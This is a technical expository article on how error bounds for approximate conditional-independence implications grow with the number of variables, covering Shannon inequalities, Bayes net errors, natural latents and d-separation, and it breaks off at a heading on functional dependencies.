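# How the error of approximate conditional-independence implications grows with the number of variables

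## What does it mean for a conditional independence to follow approximately?

A random variable A is conditionally independent of B given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if someone who already knows C learns nothing more about A from B. Shoe size and reading ability are correlated among primary school pupils, but hardly at all among pupils of the same age. Statisticians, database designers and people who build probabilistic models work with lists of conditional independence statements, and some of these statements follow from others. For example, if A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C.

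The implication problem is to determine which conditional independencies follow from others. Nearly all the work on it, which dates back to the 1970s, assumes that the starting statements (the premises) hold exactly. In measured data they never quite do. A program that searches a table of measurements for independencies finds variables that are almost independent, then treats them as exactly independent when deriving further independencies. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, asked how false the conclusion can be when each premise is slightly false, and whether this error grows with the number of variables.

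### Independence in bits

"Slightly false" needs a measure, and Kenig and Suciu take theirs from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to record the value of X with the best possible code. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a foregone conclusion has none, and a variable with k possible values has at most log₂ k. The number k is the variable's alphabet size. Conditional entropy, H(B|A) = H(AB) − H(A), is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows A (AB stands for the two variables taken together). It is zero exactly when A determines B.

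The conditional mutual information of B and C given A is

I(B;C|A) = H(AB) + H(AC) − H(ABC) − H(A).

I(B;C|A) is the number of bits that B and C still share for someone who knows A. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when B ⊥ C | A, so it can serve as the error of that statement. Without a conditioning variable, it becomes ordinary mutual information, I(B;C) = H(B) + H(C) − H(BC). It can also measure the error of a claim that A determines B, because H(B|A) = I(B;B|A).

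If C is a fair coin flip and A agrees with it 60% of the time, their mutual information is 0.029 bits. It rises to half a bit at 89% agreement and to one bit when A always agrees with C.

Let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, and let Z be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each variable has one bit of entropy and each pair has two. All three together also have two, since any two of them determine the third. So I(Y;Z) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and Y and Z are independent. But I(Y;Z|X) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1, because once X is known, Y and Z determine each other. Conditioning can create dependence as well as remove it, so adding or dropping conditioning variables can make a true independence statement false.

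Most of what follows rests on one identity, the chain rule:

I(B;CD|A) = I(B;C|A) + I(B;D|AC).

By the chain rule, the information that C and D together carry about B is the information C carries plus what D adds once C is known. In the coin example, Y and Z together determine X, so I(X;YZ) = 1 bit, which is the sum of I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Z|Y) = 1.

The last measure is the KL divergence between two distributions, D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). It is the expected extra code length, in bits, from using a code built for Q when P is the true distribution. The mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of A and B to the product of their marginal distributions.

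### From exact to approximate implication

Take a set of premises σ₁, …, σₘ and a conclusion τ, all of them conditional independence statements. In Kenig and Suciu's terms the exact implication holds if τ has error zero in every distribution where all the premises have error zero. The approximate implication holds if there is a finite constant λ such that

error(τ) ≤ λ · (error(σ₁) + … + error(σₘ))

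in every distribution. The constant λ is the approximation factor. One can also give each premise a coefficient of its own, which comes to the same thing with λ as the largest of them.

An approximate implication always yields the exact one, because if the terms on the right are zero, the left side, which cannot be negative, must also be zero. Kenig and Suciu ask whether an exact implication also yields an approximate one. It does not always, because for some exact implications no finite factor makes the inequality hold.

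The three-variable inference from the opening paragraph is their first example. Its premises are A ⊥ B and A ⊥ C | B, and its conclusion is A ⊥ C. The chain rule splits I(A;BC) in two ways, depending on which of B and C comes first:

I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;BC) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

The last term on the right is not negative, so dropping it leaves

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

The factor is 1, so if the premises are off by 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the conclusion is off by at most 0.03. No smaller factor works in every case. For example, let B be a coin unrelated to anything else, and let A agree with C 60% of the time. Then I(A;B) is zero, while I(A;C|B) and I(A;C) are both 0.029 bits, so the two sides of the bound are equal. In other cases the conclusion's error is smaller than the bound. With the matching coins in the roles of A, B and C, the conclusion has no error even though the premises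 have a total error of one bit.

The derivation used only the chain rule and the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative. Shannon inequalities are those that follow from that fact and the non-negativity of conditional entropy. A polymatroid is any assignment of numbers to sets of variables that satisfies all the Shannon inequalities and gives the empty set zero. Every entropy function is a polymatroid, so a bound proved for all polymatroids holds for all distributions. It may be looser than necessary, because some polymatroids are not the entropy function of any distribution.

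The usual rules of inference for conditional independence, the semigraphoid axioms, are Shannon inequalities in disguise. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, writes them out in that form. Apart from symmetry there are three:

- Decomposition: from X ⊥ YW | Z infer X ⊥ Y | Z. The inequality is I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Weak union: from X ⊥ YW | Z infer X ⊥ Y | WZ. The inequality is I(X;Y|WZ) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
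- Contraction: from X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | YZ infer X ⊥ YW | Z. Here there is an equation, I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ), which is the chain rule again.

The example above is contraction followed by decomposition.

Bounds are often much better for restricted kinds of premise than for premises in general. Two common kinds in the literature are saturated statements, which mention every variable in the system, and marginal statements, which have no conditioning variables.

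### The error of a diagram

Researchers often state a whole batch of independencies at once by drawing a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows that never run in a circle, and the variables with arrows into Xᵢ are the parents of Xᵢ. The drawing stands for a factorisation: the joint distribution equals the product, over all the variables, of each one's distribution given its parents. Most people draw such nets in order to define a distribution. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* the distribution comes first, and a diagram is a claim about it, which may be true, false or nearly true. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, measure the error of such a claim as the KL divergence

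D( P(X₁,…,Xₙ) ‖ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) ).

This looks like a new kind of error, but it is a sum of the old kind. Number the variables so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. Any distribution at all equals the product of the terms P(Xᵢ | X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁), in which each variable depends on everything before it. Divide that product by the one in the diagram and take the logarithm. The result is a sum with one term per variable, namely the logarithm of P(Xᵢ | all earlier variables) over P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ). The average of that term is the information that the earlier non-parents carry about Xᵢ for someone who knows its parents. So

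error of the diagram = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ ; earlier non-parents of Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

*Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) proves this identity using a slightly different definition of the error, the smallest KL divergence from P to any distribution that fits the diagram. The two definitions agree because replacing P's own conditional distributions in the product with others cannot reduce the divergence.

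For the chain A → B → C only one term survives, and the error is I(A;C|B). For a diagram with no arrows, which claims that all the variables are independent, the error is

I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁…Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁…Xₙ).

This quantity is the total correlation, which Friedman and colleagues call multi-information. For the matching coins it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, although every pair is independent.

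A diagram over n variables therefore combines n premises into one number. Kenig uses the same n statements, usually called the recursive basis, but keeps them as a list, and this difference matters a good deal.

### What a bound can depend on

A single implication has a fixed number of variables, n, and one best λ, so λ can grow with n only across a family of implications. In such a family, the same pattern of premises and conclusion recurs for three variables, four, five and so on, and each case has its own best λ. A bound is dimension-free if its constants stay the same across the whole family. Kenig and Suciu prove upper limits on λ that run from 1, through n²/4, to (2ⁿ)! for the widest class, the implications that hold for all polymatroids. For ten variables, these limits are 1, 25 and a number with 2,640 digits. The last is surely far too high, since the largest factor they could show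 to be necessary in that class is 3.

The alphabet size k cannot affect a λ of this kind, because the same λ has to work for every distribution over every finite alphabet. But k can appear in bounds of other forms, and it also appears when an error probability is converted to bits. Suppose that an observer who sees X guesses the value of Y wrongly with probability δ. By Fano's inequality, H(Y|X) can then be as large as h(δ) + δ log₂(k − 1), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. At a 1% error rate, that is 0.08 bits if Y has two values and 0.28 bits if it has a million. Calling a bound "dimension-free" therefore doesn't specify whether it is also independent of k, which has to be stated separately.

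Proof length is a property of the derivation rather than of the implication itself. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives rules for combining diagrams, each with a rule for combining their errors, so anyone with an exact proof can track the errors through it step by step. One of the rules builds a new diagram by taking some variables' arrows from one diagram and the rest from another, and its simple form adds the two errors in full. According to the post, this overcounts the error because the new diagram uses only part of each old one, and tracking the error separately for each variable gives a tighter result. A long or careless derivation can therefore give a large factor for an implication whose true factor is small.

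### The sum and the maximum

Even when λ = 1, the bound can depend on the number of variables n, because λ multiplies the sum of the premises' errors. If each of m premises has error ε, the bound is mε, and m usually grows with n. For example, if a million premises are each off by a millionth of a bit, the bound on the conclusion's error is a whole bit.

Kenig showed that any independence that can be read off a Bayes net's graph has an error no larger than the sum of the errors in the recursive basis. If the error of the whole diagram is known to be ε, the conclusion's error is therefore at most ε, however many variables there are. But if we know only that each of the n statements in the basis has an error of at most ε, the bound grows to nε. This weaker bound applies to a structure-learning program that tests independencies one at a time and accepts those whose error falls below a threshold,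 because the program controls the maximum of the premise errors and not their sum.

The error can actually grow with the number of variables. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* includes a joint independence rule, under which the total correlation is at most nε if each of n variables shares at most ε bits of information with all the others together. For example, a thousand fire alarms might be wired to one switch, so that they all ring on one day in a thousand and are all silent on the rest. The state of any one alarm has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and the other alarms determine it, so each premise has an error of 0.0114 bits. The total correlation is 999 times that, or 11.4 bits. This growth doesn't depend on large alphabets, since the variables are binary.

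This does not always happen. If 999 fair coins are tossed and a thousandth is placed to make the number of heads even, each coin shares one bit with the rest, nearly ninety times as much as an alarm does, yet the total correlation is only one bit. The two cases differ in their dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. The premise errors in the joint independence rule add up to exactly the total correlation plus the dual total correlation. That sum is nearly all total correlation for the alarms and nearly all dual total correlation for the coins.

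The largest premise error is never more than the sum of the premise errors, so when the constants are equal, a bound in terms of the maximum is stronger than one in terms of the sum, but it is also harder to prove.

### Natural latents

These distinctions matter in practice in the study of natural latents, where n can be very large. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modellers, who may be people or machines, that make the same predictions about some observables X₁, …, Xₙ but use different latent variables. They ask when the first modeller can be certain that the second modeller's latents determine the first's. The answer depends on two conditions on a latent Λ.

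The first is mediation, which means that the observables are independent given Λ. Its error is their total correlation given Λ. This equals I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(X₃;X₁X₂|Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;X₁…Xₙ₋₁|Λ) by the identity for diagrams.

The second condition, redundancy, is that each observable alone determines Λ. Its error at observable i is H(Λ|Xᵢ), which Wentworth and Lorell require to be at most ε for every i. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. The mediation error is a sum over all the observables, whereas the redundancy error is a maximum over them. If the redundancy error is ε at each of n observables, the sum is nε.

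Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed molecular states of well-separated chunks of the gas, and the latent is the temperature. The temperature satisfies redundancy because it is the same in every chunk, and measuring any one chunk gives it very precisely. It satisfies mediation because, given the temperature, the positions and velocities in one chunk don't help predict those in another. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses pressure and temperature together as the latent, and varies the example to show that each condition can hold without the other. A single bit recording whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant but does not mediate, because the chunks still share further information about the temperature. A latent that combines pressure and temperature with the roll of an unrelated die mediates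 but is not redundant, because no chunk of gas determines the roll.

The gas example is an intuition, not a calculation, and its errors depend on how finely the temperature is rounded. If it is rounded to a hundredth of a degree, a chunk almost always determines the rounded value. But the chunks still share information about the digits lost to rounding, and the mediation error includes that shared information about once for every chunk after the first. Keeping more digits lowers the mediation error and raises the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell calculate only the redundancy error, and for a different example, a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coin is flipped a thousand times, then a thousand times more, and the latent is the median of the first batch, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch determines the latent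 to within 0.058 bits. Most of that error comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

The definition doesn't limit n, which is naturally large in the cases people care about. Wentworth and Lorell mention small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, any of which may reveal the bicycle's colour. A litre of air divides into a million cubic millimetres, each containing some 25 million billion molecules, and all these chunks share a temperature. A latent over two chunks would capture only what those two have in common, whereas temperature is appealing as a concept because it applies wherever one looks.

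With many observables, redundancy can also take a weaker form, called leave-one-out redundancy, in which the observables still determine the latent after any one of them is removed. For example, one roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, but 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as 1,000. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses this condition for its general theorems, with error bounds that grow with the size of the system.

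To get around that growth, Wentworth and Lorell suggest chunking, or grouping the observables into a few blocks and treating each block as one variable. For example, a thousand die rolls become two observables of 500 rolls each. If each observable determined the latent Λ to begin with, chunking makes neither premise worse, because a block determines Λ at least as well as any of its members does, and the blocks share no more information given Λ than their members did. Under leave-one-out redundancy, chunking makes the requirement stronger, because with two blocks, 500 rolls must determine Λ, where before 999 rolls had to.

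## Does a longer proof mean a larger error?

Deriving one conditional independence from others usually takes several steps. If the premises are slightly false, the error in the conclusion does not depend on how the conclusion was proved. Only the bound on that error can depend on the proof, and the number of steps matters less to the bound than how often the proof uses the same result.

### What each step costs

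Three of the four semigraphoid axioms (symmetry, decomposition and weak union) do not increase the error. The fourth, contraction, adds the errors of its two inputs. This sum is exactly the error of the output, so the bound from a single contraction is not loose.

Kenig combines the steps that do not increase the error into one lemma. Starting from X ⊥ Y | Z, one may drop variables from X and Y, or move them into Z. Variables already in Z must stay there, because dropping them can increase the error.

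Some proofs also use a fifth rule, intersection, under which X ⊥ Y | ZW and X ⊥ W | ZY together imply X ⊥ YW | Z. The rule fails, for example, when Z is empty and X, Y and W are copies of the same fair coin flip. Both premises then hold exactly, but X shares a full bit of information with Y and W. Intersection is valid when every combination of values has positive probability, but Kenig proved that even then it has no finite approximation factor.

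An extra premise fixes this. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, show that if the two premises have errors of at most ε, and Y and W share at most δ bits given Z, then the conclusion's error is at most δ + 2ε. Two uses of the chain rule are enough to prove it:

I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|ZW) + I(X;W|Z)

I(X;W|Z) ≤ I(XY;W|Z) = I(Y;W|Z) + I(X;W|ZY).

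For the three copies of a coin, ε is zero and δ is one bit, so the bound is exact. Faller and Janzing conclude from such inequalities that a dependence too weak for a statistical test to detect still constrains the results of other tests, almost as much as exact independence would. A later test that agrees with the earlier ones may therefore be poor evidence for a model, because the earlier results nearly determined its outcome.

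All this relies on the chain rule for entropy being exact, so that using it adds no error. The rule is only approximate in algorithmic information theory, which replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, lists the conditional version of the rule among the standard facts of that theory, and it holds only up to a term proportional to the logarithm of the strings' total length. A bound in that theory can therefore gain another such term each time its proof uses the rule.

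### Using the same result twice

Suppose that A ⊥ BC has error ε. Decomposition gives A ⊥ B and weak union gives A ⊥ C | B, each with an error of at most ε. Contraction then combines the two into A ⊥ BC, and adding their bounds gives 2ε. The proof returns to its premise with twice the error bound. Repeating these steps ten more times would multiply the bound by another 1,024.

The actual error has not changed, because by the chain rule I(A;B) and I(A;C|B) add up to I(A;BC), which is at most ε. Either term can be as large as ε, but not both at once. Bounding each separately ignores this limit on their sum.

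Each step at most doubles the largest bound so far, because a contraction adds two earlier bounds and neither exceeds that largest one. After L contractions, step-by-step counting therefore gives a factor of at most 2ᴸ, and the circular proof reaches this limit.

The factor for a particular proof can be found by writing the proof as a tree, with the whole derivation of an intermediate result copied wherever the proof uses it. The coefficient of each premise is the number of times it appears in the tree. A proof with a thousand contractions has a factor of 1 if each premise appears once, whereas the circular proof has a factor of 1,024 with only ten contractions. No one would write the circular proof on purpose, but a long proof may well use one lemma in several places, and a program that applies the axioms mechanically does nothing to avoid such repetition.

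### The best factor

To find out how large the factor has to be, one can ignore proofs and search for the worst case directly. The best factor obtainable from Shannon inequalities is the answer to this problem:

maximise error(τ) over all polymatroids in which error(σ₁) + … + error(σₘ) = 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the entropies of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of variables. Each error adds and subtracts these entropies, as does each Shannon inequality. Fixing the sum of the premise errors at 1 loses no generality, because multiplying every entropy in a polymatroid by the same positive number gives another polymatroid with the same ratio of errors.

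The linear program for inferring A ⊥ C from A ⊥ B and A ⊥ C | B has seven unknowns. Its maximum is 1, the same factor the chain rule gave.

Kenig and Suciu prove that the maximum is finite whenever the exact implication holds for all polymatroids. The polymatroids on n variables form a cone with flat sides and finitely many edges, and every polymatroid is a sum of non-negative multiples of polymatroids on these edges. On an edge where the premise errors are all zero, the exact implication makes the conclusion's error zero too. On each of the other edges, the ratio of the conclusion's error to the sum of the premise errors is finite. The largest of these ratios is λ, because the ratio for a sum can't exceed the largest ratio among its parts. Neither this argument nor Kenig and Suciu's general limit of (2ⁿ)! uses a derivation of the implication.

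The linear program also produces a proof. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a non-negative weight to each Shannon inequality, so that the weighted inequalities add up to

λ · (error(σ₁) + … + error(σₘ)) − error(τ) ≥ 0.

So there is always a proof with the best factor, though it may be long and hard to follow. *User Manual CAI version-1.0* (2019), which documents an open-source toolbox for such problems, credits the information theorist Raymond Yeung with the linear-programming method and notes that the dual solution can be turned into a readable proof. Kenig and Suciu used ITIP, a program based on Yeung's method, to check that an implication with six premises needs a factor of 3. According to *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (2024), a later cloud-based version, AITIP, either proves an inequality or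 gives hints for constructing a smallest counterexample.

ITIP can verify only what follows from Shannon inequalities, as *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (2021) points out. The true factor may therefore be smaller than the factor the program finds, and the program may find no finite factor for an implication that holds for all distributions.

The other limit is the size of the program, which has 1,023 unknowns and 11,530 basic inequalities for ten variables, and about a million unknowns and fifty million inequalities for twenty. Each program also covers only one value of n, so showing that λ stays the same across a whole family of implications requires an argument that works for every n.

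### A long proof with a factor of 1

Markov chains provide such an argument. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be a sequence in which each variable depends on the past almost entirely through the variable just before it. Write X₍<ᵢ₎ for all the variables before Xᵢ and X₍>ᵢ₎ for all those after it. The premises are

I(Xᵢ₊₁ ; X₍<ᵢ₎ | Xᵢ) = εᵢ, for i = 2, …, n − 1.

If every εᵢ is zero, the past and the future are independent given the present. To see what happens when they are not zero, choose a present, Xₖ, and use the chain rule to add the future one variable at a time:

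I(X₍>ₖ₎ ; X₍<ₖ₎ | Xₖ) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ₊₁ ; X₍<ₖ₎ | Xₖ, …, Xᵢ), with i running from k to n − 1.

The term for Xᵢ₊₁ measures what the distant past says about it once everything from Xₖ to Xᵢ is known. The corresponding premise measures what everything before Xᵢ says about it once Xᵢ alone is known. Weak union turns the second into the first, by moving Xₖ, …, Xᵢ₋₁ into the condition. That step is free, so each term is at most εᵢ, and

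I(X₍>ₖ₎ ; X₍<ₖ₎ | Xₖ) ≤ εₖ + εₖ₊₁ + … + εₙ₋₁.

The proof uses each of these premises once and does not use the ones before k. With 1,001 variables and the present at X₅₀₁, it has 499 contractions. The doubling argument alone gives a 151-digit upper bound on the factor, but the actual factor is 1.

An example shows that the factor cannot be smaller. Suppose we toss 500 fair coins, then an unrelated coin, then 500 more that each agree with their counterpart in the first batch 60% of the time. Every premise from i = 501 onwards has an error of 0.029 bits. The bound is 500 times that, or 14.5 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between the two batches of 500.

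The same premise errors can also leave the past and future almost independent. Suppose the first two coins are fair and each later coin agrees with the one two places before it 60% of the time. The odd-numbered and even-numbered coins form two separate chains. Each premise again has an error of 0.029 bits, and the bound is again 14.5 bits. But given X₅₀₁, the only link between past and future runs from X₅₀₀ to X₅₀₂, so the true error is 0.029 bits. The bound counts a new violation at every step, and most of these violations come from dependence among the variables after X₅₀₁.

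### Proofs with diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell write their proofs as a series of Bayes nets, and their rules for getting from one net to the next add error of their own.

The Frankenstein rule assembles a new diagram from parts of old ones. Suppose a distribution satisfies diagrams G₁, …, Gₘ over the same variables, and the variables can be put in a single order in which every arrow of every diagram points forwards. Then, for each variable, we can copy the incoming arrows from any one of the diagrams. Without a common order, the result might not be a Bayes net. For example, if one diagram has an arrow from A to B and another has an arrow from B to A, taking B's incoming arrows from the first and A's from the second produces a loop.

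The proof uses the fact that a diagram's error is a sum with one term per variable. Let

eⱼ(i) = I(Xᵢ ; earlier variables that are not its parents in Gⱼ | its parents in Gⱼ)

be the term for Xᵢ in diagram Gⱼ, and let s(i) be the diagram from which Xᵢ takes its arrows. With a common order, "earlier" means the same thing in every diagram, so the error of the new diagram is

Σᵢ eₛ₍ᵢ₎(i) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ eⱼ(i) = error(G₁) + … + error(Gₘ).

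The inequality holds because the middle expression includes the chosen terms and all the others, and no term is negative. This proves the simple version of the rule, in which the errors of the old diagrams add up.

The finer version stops before the inequality. If the terms for the individual variables are known, the left side gives the new diagram's error exactly. If only an upper bound on each term is known, adding the bounds for the chosen terms is still at least as good as adding up whole diagrams.

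As a small example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that agree 60% of the time. X₃ is a copy of X₁, and X₄ is a copy of X₂, each correct 89% of the time. Diagram 1 has only the arrow X₁ → X₃, and diagram 2 has only the arrow X₂ → X₄. The possible Frankenstein diagrams include one with both arrows and one with neither. The table gives their errors in bits.

| Variable | Diagram 1 | Diagram 2 | Both arrows | No arrows |
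| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₄ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.029 | 1.029 |

The simple rule gives both new diagrams the same bound, 1.058 bits. This is nearly right for the diagram with no arrows but 36 times too high for the one with both arrows. Each old diagram is badly wrong about one variable, and the diagram with both arrows uses neither of those parts. The old diagrams' total errors aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so getting a tighter bound requires keeping each variable's error separate from the start.

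The saving can grow with the number of variables. The joint independence rule is a Frankenstein construction with n diagrams, each isolating one variable and connecting all the others to each other. For the thousand coins whose number of heads is always even, the simple rule gives a bound of 1,000 bits, while the finer count gives the true value, one bit.

The next two rules add no error. Factorization transfer applies when another distribution Q fits a diagram exactly and the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is at most ε. P then satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε. The divergence is the sum of two non-negative parts, the diagram's error under P and the divergence due to Q's wrong conditional probabilities, and the rule drops the second part. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone models 100 independent flips of it as flips of a fair coin. The divergence is 2.9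 bits, all due to the wrong probability of heads. The rule gives an error bound of 2.9 bits for the flips' independence, although they are exactly independent.

The bookkeeping rule covers changes that only weaken a diagram's claim. If every distribution that fits diagram G₁ also fits diagram G₂, then for any distribution P, the error of G₂ is no larger than that of G₁. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell let Q be the product of P's own conditional distributions in G₁. Q fits G₁, so it also fits G₂, and factorization transfer then gives the bound. Adding an arrow therefore never increases the error, provided that it does not create a loop.

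Reversing an arrow can increase the error. For the matching coins, the diagram X → Z ← Y has no error, because it implies only that X and Y are independent, which they are. Reversing the second arrow gives X → Z → Y, which implies that X and Y are independent given Z, and this has an error of one bit.

Stitching joins two diagrams that share only some of their variables. An engineer might have one diagram for a boiler and another for the house it heats, with the thermostat reading and the valve setting in both. The boiler's other variables must be nearly independent of the house's other variables given the shared ones. A single ordering of the variables must also be consistent with the arrows in both diagrams, and no shared variable may have unshared parents in both. Each shared variable keeps its incoming arrows from the diagram in which it has an unshared parent, or from either diagram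 if it has none. The stitched diagram's error is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the error of the independence between their unshared variables. The arrows that stitching leaves out form a diagram over only the shared variables, and the bound is too high by exactly that diagram's error.

Wentworth and Lorell also need a rule, the Dangly Bit Lemma, for variables that are nearly determined by others. If X determines Y to within ε bits, attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X raises the diagram's error by at most ε. The exact increase is I(Y;Z|X), where Z is the diagram's other variables. This can be much less than H(Y|X), the uncertainty left in Y once X is known. If that uncertainty is noise unrelated to anything in the diagram, the increase is zero.

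Their coin of unknown bias shows what separate accounting can save in a full proof. Call the two batches of flips X₁ and X₂, and the median of the first batch M. How well does the bias Λ determine M? By the chain rule,

H(M|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(M|X₁) + H(M|X₂).

The first term is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's general theorem uses 0.058 bits for each of the other two terms, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. But M is computed from the first batch, so H(M|X₁) is zero, and only H(M|X₂) is 0.058 bits. Using a separate figure for each term, which they leave as an exercise, halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(M|Λ), calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits. It is lower because knowing the exact bias predicts M better than estimating the bias from a second batch of flips.

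## Which implications lose nothing as variables are added?

A Markov chain has a factor of 1 at any length. So does every independence that follows from the graph of a Bayes net. Two kinds of implication from database theory also keep a factor of 1, although one of them does so in fewer cases than its published theorem states.

### Independence in a graph

The premises behind a Bayes net are its recursive basis: each variable, given its parents, is independent of all the other variables before it.

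Consider a net about a bad day's travel, with five yes-or-no variables: fog (F), a strike (S), a road accident (R), a delayed flight (D) and a missed connection (M). The arrows are F → R, F → D, S → D and D → M. In the order F, S, R, D, M, the premises are:

- S ⊥ F
- R ⊥ S | F
- D ⊥ R | FS
- M ⊥ FSR | D

These premises imply other independencies, and d-separation is a way to find them from the graph alone. A trail is a path that follows arrows in either direction. A variable on a trail is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as D is on the trail F → D ← S. A set C of known variables blocks a trail if the trail contains either

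- a variable in C that is not a collider, or
- a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C.

If C blocks every trail between A and B, then C d-separates A from B.

The only trail between R and S is R ← F → D ← S. When nothing is known, the collider D blocks it, so accidents and strikes are independent. Learning that the flight was late opens the trail. If it was late and there was no strike, fog becomes more likely, and so does an accident. Learning that someone missed a connection has a similar effect, because M is a descendant of D. Learning whether there was fog blocks the trail again.

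Geiger, Verma and Pearl had shown by 1990 that d-separation finds exactly the independencies that follow from the recursive basis. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that all of these independencies follow from the basis with a factor of 1. If each of the four travel premises is off by 0.01 bits, no independence in that graph is off by more than 0.04 bits.

### A proof by KL divergence

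There is a short proof, which starts from another way to describe conditional mutual information. I(A;B|C) is the smallest KL divergence from P to any distribution Q in which A ⊥ B | C. Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, give a proof of this before turning to quantum states, for which it fails. Any such Q has the form Q(c) Q(a|c) Q(b|c), and its divergence from P splits into four parts:

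D(P‖Q) = I(A;B|C) + D(P_C‖Q_C) + D(P_A|C‖Q_A|C) + D(P_B|C‖Q_B|C).

The last three parts compare P and Q on the distribution of C, of A given C, and of B given C. None is negative, and all are zero if Q has the same three distributions as P.

Let P_G be the factorised version of P, the product of P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) over all the variables. Its divergence from P is the error of the diagram, which equals the sum of the errors in the recursive basis. P_G satisfies the basis exactly, so A ⊥ B | C also holds in P_G.

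The last ingredient is that dropping variables cannot raise a KL divergence. The divergence over all the variables equals the divergence over A, B and C plus the average divergence of the remaining variables given those three, and the second part is not negative. Therefore

I(A;B|C) ≤ D(P_ABC‖P_G,ABC) ≤ D(P‖P_G) = sum of the errors in the basis,

where the subscript ABC means that the other variables have been dropped. The argument uses neither the number of variables nor the alphabet size, so the factor is free of both.

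The proof also establishes more than the theorem states. P_G doesn't depend on the conclusion, so a single distribution close to P satisfies every independence in the graph at once. Pinsker's inequality uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability. If the total error is 0.01 bits, the probabilities of any event under P and P_G differ by at most 0.059.

Adding variables downstream of the conclusion does not increase the error bound. If a variable is not in A, B or C and has no descendants there, we can delete it and its premise from the graph before starting. The independence of accidents and strikes therefore needs only the first two travel premises, and its error is at most 0.02 bits however many further consequences of the delay we add.

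### A proof from Shannon inequalities

The argument above is about probability distributions, but Kenig proves the bound for all polymatroids, so Shannon inequalities are enough to prove it. The proof is by induction on n. It removes the last variable, Xₙ, and uses the bound for the other n − 1. Xₙ appears only in its own premise, and no arrow leaves it. The proof then considers three cases.

- If the conclusion doesn't mention Xₙ, the premise for Xₙ is unnecessary, because removing a variable cannot open a trail.
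- If the conclusion is AXₙ ⊥ B | C, let Z be the parents of Xₙ that are not in A or C. None of them is in B, since an arrow would then join B directly to Xₙ. By the chain rule, I(AXₙ;B|C) ≤ I(AZ;B|C) + I(Xₙ;B|ACZ). The premise for Xₙ bounds the second term, and the other premises bound the first. They can do so because AZ and B are also separated given C: an open trail from B to a parent in Z would continue along the arrow into Xₙ.
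- If the conclusion is A ⊥ B | CXₙ, then C must also separate Xₙ from A or from B. We can therefore move Xₙ out of the condition and onto one side, which gives the previous case. Weak union moves it back at no cost.

Each premise enters the bound once, so the factor stays at 1.

Kenig also gives a family of cases in which the bound is exact for every n. The premises are X₁ ⊥ Xᵢ | X₂…Xᵢ₋₁, for i from 2 to n, and the conclusion is X₁ ⊥ X₂…Xₙ. By the chain rule, the conclusion's error equals the sum of the premise errors in every distribution. For example, let X₂ to X₁₀₀₁ be independent fair coin tosses, and let X₁ be 1 if the number of heads is even and 0 otherwise. The first 999 premises hold exactly, and the last premise and the conclusion each have an error of one bit.

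This guarantee does not hold for undirected graphs, where a missing line between two variables means that they are independent given all the rest. Deriving further independencies from the graph can require the intersection rule, and Kenig points out that their error can then exceed any fixed multiple of the error in the premises. For example, suppose three people record the result of the same coin toss as A, B and C, each with a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong. The premises A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ C | B are each off by 0.007 bits, but the conclusion A ⊥ BC is off by 0.99 bits.

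### Functional dependencies

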